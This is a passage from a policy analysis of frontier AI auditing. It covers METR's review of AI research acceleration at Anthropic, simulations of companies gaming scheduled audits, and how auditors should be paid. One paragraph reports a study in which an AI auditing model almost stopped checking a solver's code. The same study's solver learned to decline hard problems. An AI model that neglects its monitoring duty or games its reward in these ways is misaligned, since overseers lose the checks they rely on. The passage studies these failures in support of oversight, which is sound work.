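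METR got better terms for a much deeper assessment, which it published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. As mentioned earlier, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from this assessment.

The auditor saw less in the review without redactions. A report may be unredacted only because the auditor was never shown anything secret, so a government that ranked audits by how little the developer removed from the report would reward developers for showing auditors less.

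### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its November assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

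*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. This is a real gap, because METR had to rely on Anthropic's records to learn what those models could do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

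Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and writing code faster doesn't shorten the training runs that researchers have to wait for.

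The public case is weaker than the one METR saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Whether the acceleration will continue depends heavily on bottlenecks, so outsiders are missing the evidence they would most want to check.

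### The August report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that research was significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast.

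Anthropic's private report was less definite than the public version about whether the acceleration was below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

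The public read that the factor was below two and was not told that the company privately thought it could plausibly be higher. That omission was more serious than the trivial difference between 1.97 and 2.

Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. She wasn't describing her own investigation.

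METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. At the pace METR measured that month, time horizons double in less time than this delay. A correction this late is useful for judging the company's next report but can do little about the models it describes.

In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. METR wrote that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also wrote that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR still agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because it had seen evidence the public hadn't.

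### Anthropic's reasons and what they reveal about intent

Anthropic told a committee of the British House of Commons that it broadly agrees with the main findings. In the company's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, explains that the redactions removed commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other developers. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard to verify and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

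This argument is reasonable, because if the missing pages explain how to do AI research faster, publishing them could speed up the race that the audit is meant to make safer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a second reason for secrecy, that some safety information could help malicious actors. The company's answer is to give evaluators access like an employee's and let them publish their conclusions. It has started with METR and is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

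But the argument justifies keeping the evidence only from competitors and the public. In a reply under the same title, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked for the full report in confidence by 11 December. He accepted the commercial case against publication but said it doesn't rule out confidential disclosure to Parliament. He's right, unless Anthropic believes the committee would leak the report. Byrne also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

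None of this shows that Anthropic followed the conditional strategy, which would require evidence that the company took fewer precautions because it expected a weak auditor. Its public statement was more reassuring than its private one, but that could be the result of spin, caution about an uncertain number, or a drafter who thought "less than two" was accurate. Anthropic also gave METR the document that exposed the difference, which would be odd if the company were trying to hide it.

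The stated purpose of the redactions fits what METR says about them, but they also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and said the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic may also be unrepresentative. A developer that lets an auditor in for eleven weeks is probably among those with the least to hide, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how one that would refuse behaves. It would therefore be a mistake to punish Anthropic for what METR found while ignoring companies where nobody has looked, and doing so would teach those companies to keep auditors out.

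### Gaming audits that happen on a schedule

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate how invented companies behave when audits repeat, which a single assessment can't show. In each of 12 rounds, a company reports a number between 0 and 1, which might represent the share of dangerous requests its model refuses. The true number drifts slightly from round to round. The auditor commits to a policy before the company chooses how to report.

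The simulated companies have five ways to cheat:

- report an old number and so delay bad news
- add a small constant to the truth
- measure in several defensible ways and report the most flattering result
- base the report on less data when the true number is bad, so that the auditor has to tolerate a larger error
- report honestly in rounds when an audit is due and cheat in the others

The third strategy looks almost innocent but works nearly as well as lying. In the benchmark, the company reports the best of five estimates, each typically off by 0.04. This inflates the report by about 0.047 on average, compared with 0.05 for a company that lies outright. The choice between "less than two" and "roughly two" in Anthropic's report is similar but milder, whatever the motive was.

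The auditor flags a report if it differs from the truth by more than chance would explain. For a reported value of 0.5, with no extra tolerance, the limit is about 0.03 for a report covering 1,000 cases and about 0.10 for one covering 100. The auditor would therefore catch an exaggeration of 0.05 with 1,000 cases but miss it with 100. Burnat and Davidson prove that under this rule a moderate lie can go undetected in two ways, by appearing in a round without an audit or by resting on little evidence.

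The study tests five audit policies. The auditor can check one round, every third round, or four rounds picked at random and announced in advance. It can also check every third round and reject any report based on fewer than 500 cases, or start with occasional audits and check every round once it sees a suspicious gap.

Rejecting small samples stops a company from exploiting thin evidence, but only in rounds with an audit. Escalating to extra audits fails completely against a company that knows the regular schedule, because the company is honest during every scheduled audit and so never triggers the extra ones.

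Keeping a random schedule secret defeats that trick without adding to the auditor's work. If the auditor secretly picks 4 of the 12 rounds at random, a company that lies in one round has a 33% chance of being audited in that round. The chance that at least one of its dishonest rounds is audited rises to 75% if it lies in three rounds and 97% if it lies in six.

These results expose a weakness in how outsiders test frontier models. The developer chooses when pre-release testing happens and knows when it ends. Evaluators with permanent access could pick their own dates, which may be more useful than the additional documents they can read. The results don't measure how often real companies cheat, because Burnat and Davidson chose the strategies themselves and didn't fit them to data.

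### When customers stop checking

Developers also respond to customers, who can check a product themselves or rely on someone else's check. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game. A developer makes either a safe product, which costs extra, or an unsafe one, which exposes it to a penalty. Some customers always use the product and some never do. Others check every time and stop using it if they find it unsafe. A fourth group checks until it has seen enough good behaviour, then checks only occasionally.

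In an invented example, a customer who uses the product for all 10 rounds is worth 10 per round to the developer, safety costs the developer 2, and a customer who checks leaves after one bad round. The table gives the developer's average payoff per round.

| Customers | Safe product | Unsafe, penalty of 1 | Unsafe, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Check every time | 8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
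| Stay away | −2 | 0 | 0 |

When customers check whether products are safe, safety is the more profitable choice for developers even if the penalty is small. But once every product is safe, customers bear the cost of checking for no benefit, so they gradually stop. Developers can then profit by becoming unsafe again if the penalty is 1, but not if it is 3.

A large penalty isn't sufficient either. If bad experiences have driven customers away, a developer has no reason to pay for safety, because it has no buyers. Cheap checks solve this problem, since a customer can try the product once, check whether it's safe, and lose little if it isn't. Bashir and colleagues find that safe products become widely used only when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and customers can afford to check at least occasionally. They conclude that policymakers should keep the cost of checking low.

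One of the paper's examples of a check is looking up how regulators have audited a system, which takes little effort. In the model, a check reveals what the developer did, but a weak auditor's report shows mostly that an audit took place. If customers treat reading such a report as a check, a weak audit can reduce how much they actually check what the developer did.

### Whether a weak audit is better than none

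The case for weak audits is that even a brief review finds gross flaws and can lead to stronger audits later. METR's work at Anthropic supports the second point, because within about a year it grew from reviews of written reports to eleven weeks inside the company. METR would have had trouble asking for that access without the earlier reviews, which gave it specific complaints about missing evidence.

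Critics of weak audits worry about false assurance: people who trust a pass use systems that they would otherwise have avoided. How much extra use would cancel the benefit is easy to calculate. An auditor with detection rate d stops a share d of unsafe systems and passes the rest. If a pass makes customers use each system more, the audit increases the use of unsafe systems when

use with a pass / use without an audit > 1 / (1 − d)

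With d = 0.1, an 11% rise in use is enough to make things worse. With d = 0.5, use would have to double, and with d = 0.9 it would have to grow tenfold. These figures assume that developers don't change their behaviour. A strong audit also makes some developers safer, so use could rise even further before things got worse. A weak audit doesn't have this effect, because developers who recognise it as weak carry on as before.

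An 11% rise seems quite possible if a hospital or ministry requires an audit before buying an AI system but accepts any audit. It seems unlikely if the audit report only adds a few pages to what a sceptical buyer already reads. So the danger lies mainly in treating a passed audit as permission to buy.

The verdict also spreads more widely than its caveats. METR's review in May agreed that the risk was very low but found the published case for this inadequate, and a busy reader will remember the agreement.

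Developers' own verdicts carry the same danger. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were missing for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August and downgraded the verdict it had given in February. METR's review of the February report concerned automated research, where a missing bioweapon filter wouldn't show up. Anyone who took that review as approval of the whole company would have been wrong, through no fault of METR's.

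A weak audit is useful when it flags a problem, but it does harm when people rely on a passing result. A government could therefore investigate any problems a weak audit flags and give developers no credit for passing. This would keep most of the benefit, although developers would have less reason to volunteer for audits.

No public study seems to have examined whether frontier developers take fewer precautions when they expect a weak auditor, or how much more people use a model that has passed an audit. The second question would be fairly easy to study. A researcher could give procurement officers the same description of an AI system, randomly add a weak audit report for half of them, and compare how many in each group would buy it. The formula above gives how large the difference can be before the audit does harm.

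Developers are harder to study because only about six companies matter here. In Gujarat, in western India, there were hundreds of factories, so researchers could randomise how pollution auditors were hired and paid. An experiment on AI developers could instead vary the audit within each company, by secretly choosing some models or safeguards for a deeper inspection and announcing which ones would get only a light one. If the company takes more care where it expects the deeper inspection, it is following the conditional strategy. If it takes equal care everywhere, weak audits at least aren't making it careless.

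A simpler study would record each company's precautions, such as how many days it spends on safety tests and how many known problems remain at release, before and after it hires an auditor. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, so researchers who want a clean baseline have less than four weeks to measure it.

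## Paying auditors so that they invest in skill

Skilled auditors make developers more careful, but they have to pay for their own skill. In Bova's model, a skilled auditor catches 60% of unsafe developers and an unskilled one catches none, yet the skilled auditor earns 1 unit less per client before the government intervenes. At the prices estimated earlier, that unit would be worth about $2.3 million, the difference in price between a capable auditor with six clients and a cheap one.

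The government would like to pay only skilled auditors, but it can't tell which ones they are. Suppose it pays every auditor the same amount, g, for each client. A skilled auditor then earns g − 1 and an unskilled one earns g. The difference is still 1 however large g is, so a flat payment may attract more auditors but gives none of them a reason to become skilled. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

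The government has to base auditors' pay on what it can observe, which is whether an auditor caught an unsafe developer or missed one. Bova compares two ways of doing this. An **adversarial incentive** pays the auditor an amount g only when it catches an unsafe developer. A **vigilant incentive** pays every auditor g and takes the money back if the auditor missed an unsafe developer. The table shows what an auditor earns per client.

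| What developers do | Adversarial, skilled | Adversarial, unskilled | Vigilant, skilled | Vigilant, unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | g − 1 | g |
| Always unsafe | 0.6g − 1 | 0 | 0.36g − 1 | 0 |
| Safe only under a skilled auditor | −1 | 0 | g − 1 | 0 |

### Why paying for catches fails

Adversarial incentives, or bounties, seem efficient because the government pays nothing until an auditor finds something, and the best auditors earn the most. Bova accepts that bounties would work for a while in a market full of unsafe developers, because auditors would compete to build better tests, but problems begin once the tests are good enough to change what developers do.

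The auditor chooses first, and developers see its choice. If the auditor becomes skilled, developers take precautions, so it finds nothing to report and its payoff is −1. If it stays unskilled, developers skip the precautions, but it never detects this and its payoff is 0. The auditor therefore stays unskilled, and raising the bounty doesn't change this because the auditor collects no bounty in either case.

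A higher bounty can even make things worse if unskilled auditors catch a few unsafe developers. With a detection rate of 0.1 and a bounty of g = 5, an unskilled auditor earns 0.5 per client by catching developers who are careless because the auditor is weak.

The problem is worse because real auditors can also choose how skilled to be, and a bounty pays best for skill just short of the level that deters developers. In the main example from the race model, developers become safe once the detection rate passes 0.41. An auditor with a rate of 0.40 leaves them unsafe and collects an average of 2 per client at g = 5, while one with a rate of 0.60 collects nothing because developers are already safe.

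Bova compares complacent auditors to the credit rating agencies that overlooked new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–8. The comparison is only partly apt, because the agencies took fees from the companies whose products they rated and received no bounties. But it does show that an auditor can keep its reputation for years after its methods become outdated.

### Taking the money back after a miss

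Under a vigilant incentive, a skilled auditor whose clients are all safe keeps its payment and earns g − 1. An unskilled auditor's clients are unsafe, so it keeps the payment only if it catches them anyway. If w is the unskilled auditor's detection rate, its average earnings in Bova's table are w²g. Skill pays when

g − 1 > w²g, or g > 1 / (1 − w²)

A different cost gap would replace the 1 in the numerator. With a gap of 1, the payment has to exceed 1 if unskilled auditors catch no unsafe developers, and 1.33 if they catch half. When unskilled auditors catch more, they lose their payment less often, so it takes a higher payment to encourage skill. Skill is also less necessary then. In the main example, an auditor that catches half already deters developers, so 1.33 matters only nearer the edge of the dilemma zone, where deterrence requires a higher detection rate.

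Bova doesn't explain why the detection rate is squared. The square would make sense if one auditor audited both developers in a race and had to catch both to keep its payment. But it doesn't fit Bova's report that, for g = 2, auditors become skilled even when developers are always unsafe. With the square, a skilled auditor of such developers earns 0.36 × 2 − 1 = −0.28, which is less than the 0 it would earn without skill. Without the square, it earns 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2, so investing in skill is worthwhile.

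The simulation therefore probably used the plain detection rate, as do the calculations below. If unskilled auditors catch nothing, the condition above is the same under the plain rate and the printed formula. If they catch half, the payment needed is 1.33 under the printed formula but 2 under the plain rate, so a government that relied on the printed formula could pay far too little.

### Fifty auditors and fifty developers

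Real companies don't always work out their best reply, so Bova also models auditors and developers who learn by copying each other. There are 50 of each. Every so often, one of them compares itself with a randomly chosen peer and may switch to the peer's strategy, with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × how much more the peer earns))

β measures how strongly players respond to their peers' success. Bova sets it so that a player is at least 90% likely to copy a peer whose earnings are one standard deviation higher. Players also try new strategies at random, but so rarely that each one either spreads to the whole group or dies out before the next appears. At almost any time, therefore, all auditors share one strategy and all developers share another. Auditors have two possible strategies and developers have three, so the system has six possible states, and Bova calculates how much time it spends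 in each.

The main results use g = 1.2 and a detection rate of 0.6. With bounties, no auditors invest in the long run, and developers in the dilemma zone behave as if there were no audits. With vigilant incentives, many auditors become skilled and developers act much more safely, but the improvement isn't permanent.

The relapse into unsafe behavior begins while audits are working. When auditors are skilled, developers that are always safe earn as much as those that are safe only because the auditor is skilled, so the first kind can take over by chance. An unskilled auditor then keeps its payment, because it has no unsafe clients to miss, and saves the cost of skill, so other auditors copy it. Developers then discover that they can skip precautions, and start doing so again.

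Recovery depends on which kind of unsafe developer has taken over. If developers respond to their auditor's skill, an auditor that invests makes its clients safe and earns 0.2 instead of 0, so skill spreads. If developers are unsafe whatever their auditor does, an auditor that invests keeps its payment only 60% of the time and earns 0.72 − 1 = −0.28 on average. Skill then doesn't spread until developers who respond to it reappear by chance.

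A simplified version of the model gives a rough idea of how long these stages last. In this version, a better-paid strategy always takes over the group once somebody tries it, a worse-paid one never does, and an equally paid one does one time in 50. At a vigilant payment of 1.2, auditors are skilled about 65% of the time and developers are unsafe about 34% of the time. Nearly all of the unsafe time occurs while developers are ignoring their auditor.

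### What weakens the result

Bova's most worrying sensitivity test reduces the number of developers from 50 to 10. Vigilant incentives still help, but fewer auditors are skilled in the dilemma zone, where society needs them, and more are skilled where the risk is low. Bova concludes that auditing may then be too weak to protect society. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 does not change the results, although Bova suspects it would if the model included competition between auditors.

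Small groups do worse because a losing strategy can spread by luck. In the main example, a developer with a skilled auditor earns less by being unsafe than by being safe. If one developer out of 50 tries being unsafe, the whole group ends up copying it about once in 80,000 attempts. With 10 developers this happens about 4% of the time, and with six about 12%. But six rich companies that study each other closely are unlikely to copy a losing strategy by accident. Bova acknowledges that large companies may reason ahead more and imitate less. For them, the simple argument about the auditor's best choice is probably a better guide than the simulation.

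The cost of skill matters more in practice. If skill costs nothing extra, skilled auditing is the norm even with little help. If the extra cost of skill is larger than the payment, vigilant incentives can't make auditors skilled. A payment of 1.2 corresponds to about $2.8 million per client, or $16.6 million a year for six clients. The earlier estimates put the extra cost at about $3.3 million if auditors have to keep replacing their tests with much longer ones. A government that still paid $2.8 million would then get no more skill than if it paid nothing, so it should review the payment at least once a year while models improve this quickly.

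Paying auditors too much can also do harm. If the payment is above 1/0.6, or about 1.67, skilled auditors make money even from developers who are always unsafe. That ends the long unsafe periods, but it also keeps auditors skilled in cases where they slow developers down and society would gain from speed. With a lower payment, auditors stop investing in skill when they can't deter anyone, which Bova sees as an advantage. It becomes a weakness if a disaster would do great harm to outsiders, and Bova agrees that larger payments are then justified.

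Bova also tests a mixture of the two incentives. When 10% of the money goes to bounties, the system works slightly less well than before, and when 20% does, it collapses. A simple explanation is that the vigilant part of the payment becomes too small, rather than that bounties themselves do harm. Taking 10% out of a payment of 1.2 leaves 1.08, which still covers the cost gap of 1, but taking out 20% leaves 0.96, which doesn't.

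A bounty on top of the full vigilant payment should do better. Suppose the government keeps the payment at 1.2 and adds 0.8 for each unsafe developer caught. A skilled auditor whose clients are always unsafe then earns 0.6 × (1.2 + 0.8) − 1 = 0.2, so it keeps investing. In the simplified model, developers are unsafe about 3% of the time instead of 34%. Raising the vigilant payment to 2 has the same effect, but costs 2 per client even when every developer is safe. In that case, the bounty would save about $11 million a year with six clients. But the bounty would also keep auditors skilled where society prefers speed, so it suits systems that could seriously harm outsiders.

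The vigilant payment has a loophole that doesn't appear in the model, because the model's auditors never raise false alarms. An unskilled auditor could call every client unsafe, so that it never missed anything and always kept its money. To prevent this, the government would have to demand evidence for each alarm and take the payment back for false alarms as well as misses. A skilled auditor that wrongly flags 10% of safe clients would then need a payment above 1/0.9, or 1.11, to cover the cost of its skill. At the 31% false alarm rate of the human auditors in the sabotage experiment, it would need 1.45.

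### Whether larger bounties would work

Bova's comparison at g = 1.2 is a slightly unfair test of bounties. Even if every developer were unsafe, a skilled auditor would earn only 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 in bounties, less than its skill costs. No auditor would invest for that amount whether or not developers adapted, so the comparison alone doesn't show that larger bounties would also fail.

At g = 5, catching always-unsafe developers earns a skilled auditor an average of 3, well above the cost of skill. Bounties still fail if developers can see who is skilled. When auditors invest in skill, developers become safe, so the auditors lose their bounty income and give up their skill. Developers who respond to skill then become unsafe again, but no auditor can profit from investing, because its clients would become safe if it did. In the simplified model, developers are unsafe about 97% of the time. Bova's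 claim that more spending can't make bounties work is therefore correct when auditor quality is visible.

When developers can't tell which auditors are skilled, the result is quite different. Let u be the share of developers that are unsafe. A skilled auditor's average bounty income is g × d × u, and auditors keep investing until that just covers their costs. The share of unsafe developers therefore settles at

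u = 1 / (g × d)

which is one-third for g = 5 and d = 0.6. Doubling the bounty would halve it. Bounties work in this case, although some developers have to stay unsafe, since otherwise nobody would pay for skill.

Vigilant incentives lose their advantage in this case. A skilled auditor keeps its payment for every safe client and for each unsafe one it catches, while an unskilled auditor keeps it only for safe clients. The reward for skill is the difference, g × d × u, the same as with a bounty. At g = 1.2 it can't exceed 0.72, so no auditor invests. The case for a vigilant payment of 1.2 therefore depends on developers being able to recognise a skilled auditor. They often can, as described earlier, but when they can't, the government needs to pay more than 1.67 under either scheme.

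### The same problem in police work

Economists have studied this conflict for decades in inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another, the inspector, decides whether to check. Checking costs the inspector money and earns a reward only if it uncovers a violation. In the standard game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. A player who was sure of not being checked would break the rule, and an inspector who was sure the rule would be obeyed wouldn't spend money on checking, so both have to be somewhat unpredictable.

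Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the equilibrium in two short formulas:

- share of people who commit crimes = cost of an inspection / reward for a catch
- share of inspectors who inspect = gain from the crime / penalty

For example, suppose an inspection costs 1 and catching a criminal earns the inspector 4, while a crime earns the criminal 4 and the penalty is 10. A quarter of people then commit crimes and 40% of inspectors inspect. Doubling the penalty to 20 reduces inspections to 20% and leaves crime at a quarter. The formula for u above gives the same result for an auditor that catches only some violators. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses that more general game and finds the same kind of equilibrium, in which some people break the rule and some inspectors don't check.

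Tsebelis (1990) concluded in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* that a government that wants less crime has to change what the police gain from enforcing the law. If AI auditors are paid by bounty, harsher sanctions on developers could likewise be partly offset by auditors investing less in skill. An average detection rate of 0.5 deters the single developer from earlier if the loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating. If skilled auditors have a 60% detection rate, about 83% of auditors have to be skilled to reach that average. If the government triples the loss, only 42% have to be skilled to deter the developer. The share of skilled auditors falls to that level, and a third of developers are still unsafe at g = 5.

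People in experiments behave partly as the theory predicts. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) divided 200 participants into citizens, who could steal from each other, and inspectors, who could pay to detect theft. Larger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as expected, but also led to more inspections, which the theory doesn't predict. An earlier experiment (Rauhut, 2009) found that higher punishments led to fewer inspections. These results are the best evidence here for bounties.

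But the order of moves matters a lot. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) lets the inspector commit first, as an auditor does when it builds up its skill in full view of developers, and finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. With the numbers above, an inspector who checks slightly more than 40% of the time deters all crime and pays about 0.4 for the inspections. If the inspector checks slightly less often than 40%, everyone offends and the inspector earns about 0.4 × (4 − 1) = 1.2 from the catches. So the larger the reward for a catch, the more the inspector gives up by preventing crime.

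This helps explain why economists have recommended the opposite of what Bova does. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) quotes Gary Becker and George Stigler, who in 1974 described two ways to motivate enforcers, punishing weak enforcement or rewarding success, and preferred the second. Where offenders can't see how good the police are, the two give the same incentive for skill, and rewarding success is cheaper because the government pays only for results. But a developer that works with its auditor for weeks learns much more about the auditor's skill than a burglar learns about the police's. The 2021 paper recommends balancing the two incentives. It also finds that heavier penalties for wrongful arrest reduce false accusations but can increase crime. An auditor that lost money for false alarms would face a similar trade-off.

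Economists still disagree about penalties. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt Tsebelis's game with payoffs based on empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending after all. Ishikawa and Fontanari reach a similar conclusion by simulating 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy more successful peers. Crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles, and with very high penalties crime falls so low during a cycle that chance can eliminate it. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also work, while intermediate penalties are the most likely to end with everyone offending.

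They also find a version of Bova's complacency. When inspectors are extremely scarce compared with citizens, the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. Crime disappears if it is common at first, because inspectors become active. If it is rare, inspecting doesn't pay, so inspectors stop and everyone eventually becomes a criminal. A bounty system for AI could fail for the same reason if it started while most developers were careful.

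AI systems trained with rewards can have the same problem. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model to solve programming problems and another to look for bugs in the solutions. With one fixed set of rewards, the auditing model almost stopped looking, and partway through training it declined to challenge the solver's code 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the auditor losing its reason to inspect as correct solutions became common. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's answers to new problems were still wrong at the end of training. The rewards probably also gave the auditor too little for catching a bug.

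In another run, a program adjusted the rewards of both models during training. The share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%, partly because the solver learned to decline problems it was likely to get wrong. This was a single run with small models, but it supports reviewing auditors' pay regularly instead of setting it once. *Trust AI regulation?*, which also models the users of AI systems, likewise finds that safe AI and user trust require incentives for regulators to do their job well.

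### Bug bounties and reputation

Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. Bova cites evidence that these bug bounties consistently find vulnerabilities for about the cost of a few extra software engineers. Their success is consistent with the argument against adversarial incentives, because the company itself offers the money and wants to know about its flaws. It usually faces no penalty for them beyond having to fix them, so it has no reason to adapt its behaviour to the skill of the people looking. Better researchers also earn more from bounties, whereas auditors in Bova's model lose money by becoming more skilled.

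Bova expects bug bounties to fail in the same way as other adversarial incentives if a regulator punishes companies based on the reports. Bug bounties also can't replace audits, because they find individual vulnerabilities and are poorly suited to showing that a whole system complies with a standard.

Bug hunters also keep finding work because careful programmers still make mistakes and every update brings new ones, but in Bova's model a safe developer has no flaws to find. Suppose instead that 20% of careful developers have a serious flaw and that a skilled auditor finds 60% of these. The auditor then earns a bounty on 12% of its clients, so a bounty above 1/0.12, or about 8.3, covers the cost of its skill even if developers respond to the bounty by becoming careful. The government then pays an average of just over 1 per client, about the same as for vigilant incentives.

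This argument for large bounties depends on the assumption that unskilled auditors catch nothing. If they catch 10% of flaws and all of their clients are unsafe, they collect a bounty from 10% of clients, almost as many as skilled auditors do. The bounty then has to exceed 50, or about $115 million at the costs above, for investing in skill to be profitable. A bounty that large would also strongly tempt auditors to exaggerate. Bova warns that auditors paid for catches may invent or inflate problems when developers are safe, which would ruin trust in all audits. Bounties could also turn auditors and developers into enemies, although many of the people most concerned about safety work for the developers.

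If fame wins contracts, it gives auditors the same incentives as government payments for catching violations. An auditor that exposes a scandal becomes famous, while one whose clients behave well because it is watching has little to show for its work. Bova wants reputation systems to reward truthfulness instead, which is sensible but hard to apply, since an honest auditor can still be unskilled. Results from blind tests with planted flaws would be a better basis for reputation, because an auditor can score well on them even when all its clients are safe. If such tests became reliable enough, the government could identify skilled auditors and pay them directly, with no need to take money back.

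### Whether auditors would accept the risk

Bova acknowledges that vigilant incentives may not attract auditors to the market, since a single missed flaw could put them out of business. The model avoids this problem by assuming that an unskilled auditor does no worse inside the market than outside it.

A skilled auditor's margin at g = 1.2 is thin. It makes 0.2 per client when all its clients are safe, or 1.2 from six clients. If it misses one unsafe developer, it repays 1.2, which wipes out the year's profit. On average it makes money as long as fewer than about 42% of its clients are unsafe, but it still has to survive the years when it loses money. A miss may also come to light long after the auditor has spent the payment on salaries. The government could hold back part of each payment for a few years, but the auditor would then need capital to pay its staff until the rest arrived, which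 favours large accounting firms over small specialists.

The threat of repayment also discourages auditors from admitting mistakes. An auditor that discovers a year later that it overlooked a dangerous capability should tell the government at once, but doing so would cost it $2.8 million. Letting auditors keep most of the payment when they report a miss themselves would reduce this problem. They shouldn't keep so much, though, that an unskilled auditor could profit by waiting for others to find the flaw and then confessing.

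Auditors could profit from putting their own money at stake, at least in a simulation of a much simpler kind of audit than that of frontier AI. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes that auditors of add-on packages for AI agents put up a deposit and lose part of it when they vote for the wrong verdict. In a simulation of 20 auditors over 600 rounds, auditors who were always honest increased their deposit from 100 to 189, and those who were right 80% of the time still reached 148. Malicious auditors lost almost all of their deposit.

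That result is encouraging because it allows for honest mistakes, but the scheme treats the majority's verdict as the truth. Because frontier auditors share the blind spots described earlier, most of them could miss the same flaw, and an auditor that found it would lose its deposit.

Bova also considers a fine for negligent auditors, on top of the vigilant payment. This fine could be much smaller than the one needed to deter a developer, because an auditor doesn't share in the profits of winning the race. In the simulation, a fine of 5 almost eliminates unskilled auditors except where the risk of disaster is very low.

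Suppose the auditor pays this fine whenever a developer it missed causes a disaster. If developers are always unsafe and the risk is 60%, an unskilled auditor expects to pay 5 × 0.6 = 3 per client. A skilled auditor misses only 40% of unsafe developers, so it expects to pay 1.2. The difference of 1.8 is more than skill costs, so the fine gives auditors a reason to invest in skill even when developers ignore them. But after counting its costs and the payments it keeps, the skilled auditor still loses 1.48 per client and would do better to leave the market. Bova therefore wants to exempt auditors from the fine if they did everything they could and were honest about how confident anyone should be in their findings.

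Losing a licence is a more familiar penalty. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026, would have the government license and oversee independent verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A summary by PolicyRisk lists material misrepresentation and loss of independence among the grounds for revoking a licence. Both grounds concern honesty more than skill, although verifiers would need technical qualifications to get a licence.

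Revoking licences for serious misses would work like a vigilant incentive if auditors had enough future income to lose. Suppose an unskilled auditor keeps its first payment of 1.2 but loses its licence after that client. A skilled auditor earns 0.2 per client, so it needs more than six clients to earn more in total. With two clients a year, that takes more than three years, and few people in AI plan that far ahead. A higher payment shortens the wait. If the payment rises to g = 2, a skilled auditor earns 1 per client and overtakes the unskilled one with its third client.

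None of these payments would have much effect on METR, which took no money for its work at Anthropic and became skilled without a bounty or a vigilant incentive. Its staff evidently care about more than profit, and auditors like it are probably the cheapest source of skill. But they can't audit every developer, so the government would still need to pay other auditors. It could give non-profit auditors grants to hire staff and build tests, and use vigilant payments for commercial firms that might otherwise save money by investing less in skill.

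## Choosing who hires the auditor and checking its work

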